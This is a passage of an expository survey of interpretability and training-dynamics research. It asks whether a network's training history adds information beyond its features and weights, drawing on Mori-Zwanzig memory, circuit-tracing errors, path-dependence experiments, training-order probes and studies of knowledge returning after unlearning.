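These theories describe simplified data and networks. Gerbelot and colleagues assume a loss with a smooth slope and Gaussian inputs, which may vary more in some directions than in others. Nishiyama and Imaizumi allow other distributions but require the entries of each input to be independent, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph. In both, the input size and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio while the number of hidden units stays finite. If the number of hidden units also grows with the input size, finitely many order parameters may not be enough. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives equations for one such case, partly by non-rigorous steps, and its authors believe that no finite set can replace them.

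The length of training also stays fixed as the size goes to infinity, so the limit can miss slow changes that begin from a tiny difference. In Mignacco and colleagues' problem with three clouds, reversing the sign of every weight leaves the network's answers unchanged. An infinitely large network starts with zero overlap with the right direction and, because of this symmetry, does not learn it in any finite time. A real network starts with a small random overlap, typically about 0.0014 for 5,000 weights with a starting variance of 0.01, and training amplifies it. To match their simulations, they had to put the typical starting overlap of a finite network into the equations by hand.

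Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, consider the effects of finite width and finite data the main frontier beyond these idealised limits. These effects include differences between runs with the same settings, since in those limits such runs have the same order parameters even though their individual weights differ.

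## What do feature and circuit descriptions leave out, and can training history supply it?

The last two sections followed summaries of a network over training steps. Features and circuits usually describe how a trained network processes an input, with layers as the time steps.

In a transformer, every attention and perceptron layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total for each position in the text. The stream at all positions after a given layer is the full state at that point, so earlier layers affect later ones only through it. A list of the features active after layer 10 omits part of the stream, and the omitted part also feeds into layer 11.

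### How the omitted part creates memory

Suppose each layer has two activations, a feature z that a researcher has identified and a remainder r that the researcher has not. Each layer computes

new z = z + r, and new r = 0.5z.

Here are two inputs on their way through the network:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | z = 2, r = 0 | z = 2, r = 1 | z = 3, r = 1 |
| Second input | z = 1, r = 1 | z = 2, r = 0.5 | z = 2.5, r = 1 |

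The feature z has the same value for both inputs at layer 2 but different values at layer 3. Its layer-1 value differs between the inputs, and r at layer 2 is half that value, so z at layer 3 equals its layer-2 value plus half its layer-1 value.

What later layers do with the remainder matters more than its size. If the new z did not depend on r, the list would be a closed description however large r was, but if the new z were z + 100r, even a tiny r would spoil the prediction.

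### The Mori-Zwanzig formalism applied to depth

*The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (Venturi and Li, 2022) applies the formalism of the third section to a network's layers. In its main model, each layer computes Xₙ₊₁ = Fₙ(Xₙ) + ξₙ, where X is the list of activations and ξ is random noise, independent from layer to layer. Without the noise, this is an ordinary network. Venturi and Li prove that the model's layers form a Markov process.

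They follow the expected output given the activations at a certain layer. This expectation is written qₙ, as a function of the activations n layers before the end, so q₀ is the rule that turns the last layer's activations into the output. An operator G turns qₙ into qₙ₊₁, one layer closer to the input. The projector P maps a function to its best approximation within a set of simple functions, such as linear functions of the activations, and Q = 1 − P gives the remainder.

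Splitting qₙ into Pqₙ and Qqₙ gives qₙ₊₁ = GPqₙ + GQqₙ. The missed part has a recursion of its own, Qqₙ = QGPqₙ₋₁ + QGQqₙ₋₁, and substituting this into itself repeatedly gives

qₙ₊₁ = GPqₙ + G Σ Φ(n, m) Pqₘ + G Φ(n, 0) Qq₀, summed over m from 0 to n − 1,

where Φ(n, m) stands for n − m applications of QG in a row. The three terms are the instantaneous part, the memory and the noise term. If the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations and P keeps straight-line functions, Qq₀ is zero and the noise term vanishes.

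The memory fades with depth if every application of QG shrinks whatever function it acts on. If each application at least halves a function's size, ten of them shrink a contribution to less than a thousandth of its original size. Venturi and Li show that enough noise guarantees this shrinking whatever the weights are, but the amount required is large. When activations lie between −1 and 1 before the noise and layers are very wide, the guarantee requires uniform noise with a range of ±0.5 in the first layer, ±1.5 in the second and ±9.5 in the tenth. Ordinary networks run without added noise, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their memory fades. It might fade anyway, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

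Small weights can also keep the memory small, because a smooth nonlinear function is almost linear for small inputs. Venturi and Li trained a two-layer network with 20 units per layer while restricting the second layer's weights. The error of a linear approximation to the second layer was then 0.00075 times the size of the output function. Replacing that layer with the approximation would cut the network from 480 parameters to 61. They note that training without such a restriction does not guarantee a small memory term.

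A deep network with no memory in this sense is essentially equivalent to a one-layer network, so we should expect some memory in a network that makes real use of its depth. The theorem doesn't determine how much memory a particular feature list has. Venturi and Li project onto mathematically simple functions, which need not match features that a researcher can name. They prove the decay for expectations that run from the output back to the input, and they expect similar results for probabilities that run forwards.

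### What circuit tracing does with the remainder

Researchers who work with sparse features don't usually estimate a memory kernel. They calculate the remainder and carry it along. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a widely used version of this at the AI company Anthropic. They train a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a perceptron layer's output from its input, and let its features take the place of the perceptrons. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the output of every later perceptron layer. The prediction for layer 10 is therefore

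features at layer 10 × weights + features at layer 9 × weights + … + features at layer 1 × weights.

A cross-layer transcoder has the same form as the discrete Mori equation that Lin and colleagues fitted to weather data, with layers in place of time steps, so it builds memory into the description. It predicts the same next word as the original network more often than a transcoder restricted to one layer at a time. It also has many more weights, so the memory may not be the whole reason.

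Even so, replacing a network's perceptrons with the features changes its predictions a good deal. When Ameisen and colleagues did this to an 18-layer model, using the largest transcoder they had trained for it, the most likely next token (a word or part of one) stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. They note that errors can compound from layer to layer.

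To study one prompt, they run the original network on it, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back in. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, and the scaling factors that keep activations within range. The corrected model then matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt. They use it to build an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Its edges give the direct effect of one node on another.

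Error nodes have no incoming edges, so they look like outside influences in the graph, although the network computed each of them from the previous layer, where the listed features were also active. They correspond to the noise term in the Mori-Zwanzig equation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the errors are specific to one input, so the corrected model behaves like the original only on that input.

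Intervening on the features also changes the errors, much as r responds to z in the two-activation network. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed some features and then gave later features exactly the values that the change produced. When they kept the errors from before the intervention, the predicted effect on the output was still wrong by 0.269 on average. When they used the errors from the altered run, they reproduced the effect almost perfectly.

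### How large the remainder is

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured the remainder for four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. Each transcoder had 32,768 features per layer, and they differed in how they limited the number of active features.

| How the method limits active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
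|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty on activity | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One total for a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total for each token, across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The unexplained share is an average over layers. With the same number of features in every layer, it was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. The method that divides a fixed total number of features among the layers puts most of them in the middle of the network, where the unexplained share is highest.

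The two scores measure how much of an attribution graph avoids error nodes. Completeness measures, node by node, the share of influence that comes from features or tokens. Replacement measures the share of influence along whole paths from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. Errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the influence on every node came from errors, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, would be free of them after five steps. The best replacement score, 0.617, means that nearly two fifths of the influence passes through errors. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 prompts for which the model correctly predicted a fairly rare next token.

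Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the fourfold range they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Sparse autoencoders leave some error too. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a normalised error for single tokens of 0.162 for one design and 0.167 for another.

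These percentages don't measure how much of the behaviour is missing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a substitute reproduces a perceptron layer's output from how well the whole network works with the substitute in place. In its tests, the transcoders' unexplained variance fell between those of two substitutes built from the network's own units, but the network's predictions were much further from the original's with transcoders than with any unit-based substitute. The table above has a milder case: the method with the largest unexplained variance has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the method's larger number of active features, which offer more paths for influence.

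### When the listed part is also wrong

A description can reproduce a network's output and still get the steps wrong. Suppose a network checks in layer 1 whether a and b are both present, and in layer 2 whether that result and c are both present. A cross-layer transcoder could learn a single layer-1 feature that responds to a, b and c together and writes straight to the output of layer 2. The output would be the same, but the intermediate step would be missing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates rewrites of this type in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and finds that the usual penalties on active features can encourage them. In the example above, the rewrite uses one active feature instead of two, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply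 very different circuits for the same behaviour of a real language model.

Memory kernels fitted to data left the same freedom, since several hidden systems could produce the same kernel. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute may use different mechanisms from the original network. They check it by perturbing features and comparing the network's response with the graph's prediction. The responses mostly matched the predictions in direction, with some deviations.

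### Circuits and the inputs that researchers tried

A circuit can also be incomplete because nobody tested the inputs that would have revealed the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an automated search for circuits in five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, under five input conditions and with three independent draws of prompts. Of the connections that appeared under only one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of the three draws. Of those that appeared under every condition, 57% to 82% appeared in all three. This shared core gave the correct token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit gave it. So the main mechanism was fairly reproducible, but most of the detail that seemed specific to a condition depended on the prompts drawn.

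Better statistics can remove this kind of instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a procedure that repeats the search under a thousand random deletions from the data set and guarantees that the result will stay the same under limited changes to the data. Across 40 repetitions on 100 classes of images, the circuits from any two runs overlapped by 97% on average. Even a perfectly repeatable procedure can omit the same thing every time. If none of the test inputs activates some part of the network, deleting a few of them won't reveal that part.

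### What a training record can add

Anyone with the weights can calculate the remainder for any input, which is how error nodes get their values. We lack an explanation of the remainder that a person can use. A training record can't change these values, because training affects present behaviour only through the weights. By the inequality proved earlier, adding the record to the feature list also can't improve predictions, on average, by more than adding the weights would.

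But a researcher can use the training record to decide where to look. Suppose 500 training documents followed a rare phrase with the wrong year, and the network learned to do the same. A description of the circuit that answers questions about dates would pass every test on ordinary prompts. Someone with the training data could find the phrase, add it to a prompt and watch the answer change. The weights contain this response whether or not anyone has the data, but a researcher with only the weights would have to find the phrase among an enormous number of possible inputs. Xu and colleagues describe the same situation with encryption, where the information is present but extracting it takes too much computation.

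The training record only suggests a hypothesis, because the network may not have learned the pattern or later training may have removed it. Only running the present network can settle whether it has the pattern.

### Which questions need the training process

Some researchers think interpretation goes wrong unless it covers training. Naomi Saphra made this case by analogy with evolution in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her title refers to methods that look only at a network's final state. She argues that a feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of learning something else, and that a researcher who sees only the finished network can easily invent a purpose for it.

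One of her examples is language models in which words that are close in a sentence's grammar also have similar representations. These models might represent grammar, or the similarity might only reflect how often such words occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible for some models because of how they learn. They encode mostly local relations early in training, and they learn longer ones more easily when these can be built from short, familiar phrases.

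Whether a feature is vestigial depends on the network's current weights, so a researcher can remove the feature and see whether anything changes. No one can try every input, but knowing what the feature used to do can suggest inputs on which it might still matter. Only evidence about the past can show what the feature was for and why it arose.

Saphra's own research supplies a case of path dependence, in which separate runs end in lastingly different places. She and her coauthors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have been an earlier stage that slower runs would eventually leave, so they examined checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, while some others moved to the cluster that generalised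 better. A single finished network could not have shown this. But the claim is about where training leads, so continuing each run from its full training state would also have tested it, using more computation.

Saphra accepts that a finished network is enough to answer some questions, such as which inputs activate a unit or whether some information is available inside it. She says that causal claims need interventions, and she proposes repeating an analysis on several training checkpoints to see whether its conclusions still make sense.

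Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms during training, have taken up this programme. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data, and maps how they group different kinds of token during training. The large-scale structure was very similar in four models trained from different seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) likewise found that two sizes of Pythia developed heads for resolving ambiguous words along similar trajectories, but this comparison can't show whether other seeds would do the same.

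### How much depends on the run

The universality hypothesis holds that every training run produces the same features and circuits. If so, a run's particular history would hardly matter to a description of the resulting network. The evidence for the hypothesis depends on what one compares. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from experiments on small transformers, up to the smallest Pythia models, that separately trained networks learn the same features up to a rotation. For example, one network might represent colour along its first axis and size along its second, while another represents them along two diagonals. Rotating one set of directions would align it with the other. The paper predicts that, after such a rotation, tools based on activations will transfer between runs better than tools based on weights.

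*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads instead. They trained 26 variants of a small transformer, the shallower ones 50 times each and the deepest five times, changing only the random seed between runs. For each head in one network, they found the head in the same layer of another network whose attention patterns were most similar on 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity of the best match was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. These scores can make heads look more alike than they are, because attention weights are never negative and even unrelated heads score above zero.

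In deeper layers, the unstable heads had more influence on the output than stable heads in the same layer. The residual stream, to which all the heads write, varied much less between runs, so different sets of heads may produce similar totals. Training with weight decay made the heads considerably more alike between runs. Weight decay erased the record of the starting weights in the two-weight network, and it may do something similar here, although Bali and colleagues link the effect to the size of the weights that determine where each head attends.

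Other researchers work from the finished weights alone. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that splits the weights into parts, each of which is supposed to carry out one mechanism. Two runs of the method from different random starts found very similar parts in the same four-block transformer. This is evidence that the method finds something definite in that network, but it doesn't show that a second training run would have produced the same mechanisms. For a real language model, there is also no known answer to check the result against.

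Variation between training runs shows that history shaped the weights, but not whether describing a given network requires that history. If runs produce the same structure, the design, data and settings already predict it, so a log of one run adds little. When runs differ, as in the middle layers of Bali and colleagues' models, a circuit found in one network is weak evidence about another. A researcher then has to examine the particular network, and developers often publish the weights without a record of the training run.

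## Do features still show the training history after behaviour has converged?

Networks trained from different random seeds have different starting weights and see the data in different orders, so either could explain why they learn different features. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, removed the first cause by starting two networks from identical weights. The two learned the same tasks in opposite orders and then went through an identical final stretch of training, so any remaining difference had to come from their earlier training.

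### Opposite orders, then a common ending

The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Task A was the digits 0 to 4 and task B the digits 5 to 9. One network made ten passes through A and then ten through B, while its partner trained on B first. Both then trained on C, a set of 5,000 images of each digit, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu cleared the optimizer's momentum just before C, so from then on the partners' full training states differed only in their weights.

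Networks tend to forget an old task while learning a new one, so without the common stage, the partners would differ simply because one had last seen high digits and the other low ones. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had at least 97% accuracy on test images and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates on C.

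### How CKA compares two layers

Mutlu compared the partners' activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Simon Kornblith and colleagues developed in 2019. Both networks process the same images, and the researcher subtracts each unit's average activation. For every pair of images i and j, the researcher then multiplies the two sets of activations unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives one table per network, K and L, showing how alike the layer makes each pair of images. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

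CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA equals 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it. Mutlu defined a history score as 1 minus the partners' CKA, averaged over the second of the network's two convolutional layers and the 128-unit layer after it. A score of 0 means the partners agree perfectly by this measure.

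For a sense of scale, suppose four images show every combination of two colours and two sizes. One network represents colour and size equally strongly, and another represents colour twice as strongly as size. Their CKA is 80/√(32 × 272), or about 0.86, so the history score is 0.14, although the networks have the same two features and differ only in the strength of one.

The 16 matched pairs scored 0.139 on average, almost the same as in this example, and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. The table gives the averages from all the experiments.

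| Experiment | Pairs | Updates on C | History score | Predictions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, when accuracy first matched | 16 | up to 10,000 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| Main, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Longer training | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Rotated digits, when accuracy first matched | 5 | up to 10,000 | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| Rectified linear units, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
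| Leaky units, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

In the five pairs that trained for longer, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. It rose in four of the five pairs, which is too few to establish a trend. Mutlu claims only that the difference did not shrink towards zero.

After 10,000 updates, the partners had converged in accuracy but still gave different answers on some test images. Each network got about 1.5% of the images wrong, and partners disagreed on 2.7%, which suggests that they mostly made different mistakes. Some of the difference in their features may be related to these disagreements.

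Mutlu reports no pair that learned the tasks in the same order but from differently shuffled batches. Such a pair would also have had different histories, and might have scored well above zero. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from reversing the tasks rather than from changing the order of the data at all.

### Three controls

As a control, Mutlu tested whether either network had lost information about the digits. He froze the networks after 10,000 updates and trained a new linear classifier on the activations of each one's 128-unit layer. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracies differed by 0.09 percentage points on average and were statistically equivalent within a margin of half a point. With only 50 examples per digit, accuracy was 0.58 points higher for the networks that had learned the low digits first. Both layers therefore contained the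 information, but it was slightly easier to extract from those networks when examples were scarce.

In the main experiment, tasks A and B had different labels as well as different images. For the second control, A contained all ten digits upright, B contained all ten rotated 90 degrees, and C contained both. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162, so the effect doesn't depend on splitting the digits between tasks.

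The third control replaced the rectified linear units with leaky ones. When a rectified linear unit outputs zero, its incoming weights receive no gradient, so earlier training may switch a unit off for some images and leave it unable to learn from them. A leaky unit still has a slope of 0.01 when its weighted sum is negative. At the same learning rate, leaky units lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, and the score fell in all five pairs. A paired t-test gave p = 0.097. The rank-based Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs, so the experiment was too small to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on that test.

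Mutlu limits the claim to a small network, a simple set of images and 50,000 updates. Hysteresis in the strict sense would require the network to trace the same loop each time the training data alternated between two conditions, as a magnet does in an alternating field. Mutlu did not test this, and so claims only that the dependence on training history persists. The networks were also trained without weight decay. In the two-weight network, weight decay steadily erased the record of the starting weights.

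### How learning order changes features

Earlier experiments suggest one way the order of learning could have a lasting effect on features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs. It had to report one input directly, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd or even, which is harder. The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. This share kept growing long after the network had mastered the easy task.

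Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can build the hard feature in several ways, and a measure that looks for only one of them misses some of the feature. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard task first. *Representation biases* (2025), which returns to these experiments, also concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference. But a feature learned earlier tends to be stronger, and in the example of colours and sizes a difference in strength alone produced a score like Mutlu's.

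Theory gives a cleaner case than these experiments because it can hold behaviour exactly equal. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show that two-layer linear networks can compute similar functions with different internal representations, or different functions with similar ones. Networks whose outputs are robust to noise in the weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. Training history may therefore affect the features less when training favours robust networks.

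### Different features can still be enough

These results show that a network's behaviour does not determine its features. Whether the training history still adds information once the features are known is a separate question, and the two-weight network f(x) = abx shows why. If the feature is the activation between the two weights, then for an input of 1 it is 1 in the balanced network (weights 1 and 1) and 4 in the lopsided one (weights 4 and 0.25), although both networks give the same output. The feature differs because the starting weights differed.

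Someone who measures this activation and the output can calculate both weights, so a record of the starting weights adds nothing. If a list of features records only that the network contains a feature proportional to its input, both networks fit the list. But one learns much faster than the other, so a record of their starting weights would improve predictions. The history score would still be 0, because CKA ignores the overall scale of a layer. So neither a score of 0 nor a score of 0.139 shows whether history is needed.

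Mutlu's experiment compares whole layers, so it also doesn't show what a researcher's list of named features would contain. Showing that training history adds information beyond such a list would require networks with the same list but different histories, and a test on which they respond differently.

Finding traces of history in features can even be evidence against needing a log. A log can add at most as many bits to a prediction as are still needed to specify the log once the features are known. If the features revealed the whole history, we could work out the log from them and wouldn't need a separate copy.

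### The same final settings, reached by different paths

Some researchers test for path dependence by changing a setting during training and checking whether the result depends on its earlier values. Pollanen (2026) did this in *The Viscosity of Logic* for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it comes to favour the better one. The setting β affects how the training weighs these preferences, and Pollanen treats higher values as stronger pressure. Pollanen trained the model along two paths, one with 200 steps at β = 0.01 and the other with 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01.

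Pollanen ran both paths with five random seeds and scored the results by the log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones. On three logic questions, the average score was +0.29 for the direct path and −0.12 for the path through the higher setting. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, and the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0625, again the smallest p-value it can give for five pairs. Scores for following a required format were also lower on the path through the higher setting, at −1.02 compared with −0.76 on the direct path.

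The second path had twice as many training steps. Longer preference tuning might itself lower the logic score, though Pollanen presents the extra steps as making the decline more striking. The study has no third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, which would have separated the effect of the path from that of the extra steps. Even if the path is the cause, the models' scores already differ, so behaviour alone separates the two groups on average. The two-relay magnet was a harder case because its two samples gave the same readings. Pollanen also tested only the models' answers, not their features.

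Molnar, Xia and colleagues (2025) found no path dependence in an engineering study, *Unsupervised Neural-Implicit Laser Absorption Tomography for Quantitative Imaging of Unsteady Flames*. They trained a network to reconstruct the temperature and water vapour in a flame from the light that the gas absorbs along 32 laser beams. The loss is the error in fitting the beam readings plus a roughness penalty multiplied by a weight γ. They trained ten networks on each of several schedules for γ. Some schedules kept γ at 10⁻⁸ throughout, and others started at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁶ and switched to 10⁻⁸ halfway through training.

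The networks that switched soon joined the path of those trained at 10⁻⁸ throughout and reached the same end point. But Molnar and colleagues judged this by the two parts of the loss, not by the networks' internal activations. Mutlu's matched pairs would also look free of path dependence if compared only by accuracy. We therefore know from the tomography result that this kind of training reliably reaches the same quality of fit, but not whether the networks do so with the same features.

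### Reading training order from activations

Ger and Barak's classifier used a small recurrent network's invisible overlaps to identify the network's first task. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tried something similar with a language model in *Fresh in memory*. They took Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and trained it further in six stages. Each stage taught it facts about a different set of famous people, whose names they replaced with made-up aliases so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then asked the model about each alias, using a question it had not seen in training, and recorded its activations.

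Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell aliases learned in the first stage from those learned in the last. It was over 90% accurate on aliases they had not used to fit it, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for neighbouring stages were less accurate, especially for the earliest ones. When the activations were averaged over each stage's aliases, the averages were in the order of training along one direction. The researchers calculated this direction from two of four separate training runs, and it also put the stages of the other two in the right order, though all four runs began from the same pretrained model.

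The simplest explanation would be that the model is more confident about recent facts or has larger activations for them. To test this, the researchers selected aliases so that six activation statistics had the same distribution for early and late stages, and separately did the same with seven output statistics. The probes still worked at most positions in the text. When the model learned all the facts mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than guessing.

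They then trained the six-stage model for 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order. Nothing in this training distinguished the stages, yet the probe could still tell the first from the last with about 63% accuracy. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first few passes. Like Mutlu, they used no weight decay. When they instead repeated one stage's data at the end, its aliases moved to the recent end of the line, so the direction mostly reflects when the model last saw the data. The 63% accuracy after mixed training doesn't fit this account neatly, because by then the model had seen all the data equally recently.

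A probe that tells with 90% accuracy whether an alias came from the first or the last stage leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so a log of the stages could add no more than that to any prediction about the alias. At 63% accuracy the limit is 0.95 bits, almost the full bit that the log contains. The probe reads raw activations, whereas a researcher's description would list features. The plane that best separates the six stages accounts for only 1.13% of the variation in the activations, and the feature dictionaries in the last section left over a quarter of the variation unexplained, so a dictionary could easily miss this plane. A log might then help someone who has only the feature list, even though the activations contain the same information.

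Traces of single training examples were much weaker. In a variant where each alias appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time. Mixed training removed the signal completely.

### Reading earlier data from activations and outputs

Activations can indicate what a model learned, as well as when. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models, each finetuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into words, and also added them to the finetuned model's activations to see how its writing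 changed.

They gave the results to another language model and asked it to work out what the training had been about. It identified the broad subject in 91% of cases when it could ask the models five questions. Without the activation differences, it identified the subject in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. One model had been trained only on lists of numbers but had developed a preference for cats from them, and the activation difference pointed to cats. In that case the activations showed the effect of the training but not the data that caused it.

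The method needs a copy of the model from before the specialised training, which is itself part of the training history. It also works best when all the training data share a subject. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten specialised ones greatly reduced the trace, and with equal numbers the second language model no longer reliably identified the subject. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

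Ordinary training on a large, shuffled collection of text leaves a faint record of the text's order in a model's outputs. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the probability a model assigns to each of its training texts with the text's position in the training order. Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to later texts. The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, and even the largest accounts for about 1% of the variation. But with up to a million short texts per model, the researchers could rule out chance. In the language model OLMo, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after 544 billion more tokens of training.

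Researchers can use such weak correlations to check a proposed training order, but not to reconstruct an unknown one. Pythia's developers trained some versions of the model on a data set with duplicate texts removed, and recorded which ones. By testing the trained network, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that this record was wrong about one version, which researchers often use to study how models learn, and that it had been trained on the data set that still contained the duplicates.

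## Does training history help predict how a network responds to further training?

Mutlu's paired networks had nearly the same accuracy but different activations. Such a difference helps with prediction only if it affects what the network does later. Further training is the best place to look for an effect, because it depends on variables that have no effect on present outputs. If a network with output f makes an error e on a training input x, a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its output on another input x′ by about −ηeK(x′, x). Here K(x′, x) is the slope of f(x′) with respect to each weight times the slope of f(x) with respect to the same weight, summed over all the weights. For the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the outputs depend only on the product ab, but K is (a² + b²)xx′. Testing a network's outputs therefore reveals f but not K, which is how Ger and Barak's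 two recurrent networks could behave alike and still learn differently.

If two networks behave alike but then learn differently from the same further training, their behaviour was not a closed description, meaning it was not enough to predict how they would change. Predicting the difference may still not require their training histories. That depends on which description the networks shared and on whether measurements taken before the further training could have predicted the difference.

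### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning means training a language model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts useful for building weapons. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success by what the weights contain rather than by what the model answers. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had lost the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences. In the notation used earlier, I(weights; answer) = 0.

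Researchers tested whether unlearning removes information from Llama 3 8B by dividing the unlearned facts into two sets that give no clues to each other. They retrained the model on one set and tested it on the other, so any improvement had to come from information still in the weights. For facts from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. For invented birthdays, which the model had been taught shortly before, two of the three unlearning methods brought recovery below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on them, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test measures how much accuracy returns, not how quickly. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a different kind of retraining might recover it.

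Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, matched their models' outputs much more closely. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on texts in both languages, until their output probabilities almost agreed. When both models were then trained on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. Knowing whether a model's weights had ever encoded Korean therefore helped predict how fast it would learn Korean, even though the models' outputs were almost the same.

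Measurements of the present weights might replace knowledge of a network's training history in predicting how it responds to further training. One proposal is to measure how far unlearning has moved the weights from their original values. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with a new score in 30 unlearned models. The score is high when unlearning changes weights that matter for the unwanted material and spares weights that matter for everything else. The rank correlation with how much of the unwanted material returned after further training was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the new score, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. The score works less well at ranking methods that change nearly all the weights slightly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a measure of how much unlearning had changed a model's internal processing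 of the target material had a rank correlation of 0.65 with recovery in 11 models.

All three measures compare the current model with the model before unlearning, so using them to forecast requires a saved copy of the old weights, but not a log of the training. Other measures don't need the old weights. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a model from producing a memorised string. A probe of the edited model's activations still detected the string perfectly, and direct retraining made the model produce it again within one to three steps, though the researchers already knew which string to look for. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the current loss on the removed data, and the curvature of that loss at the current weights, to derive an upper limit on the delay before relearning. The proof assumes that the loss surface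 is shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of deep networks.

### Refusals that wear away at different rates

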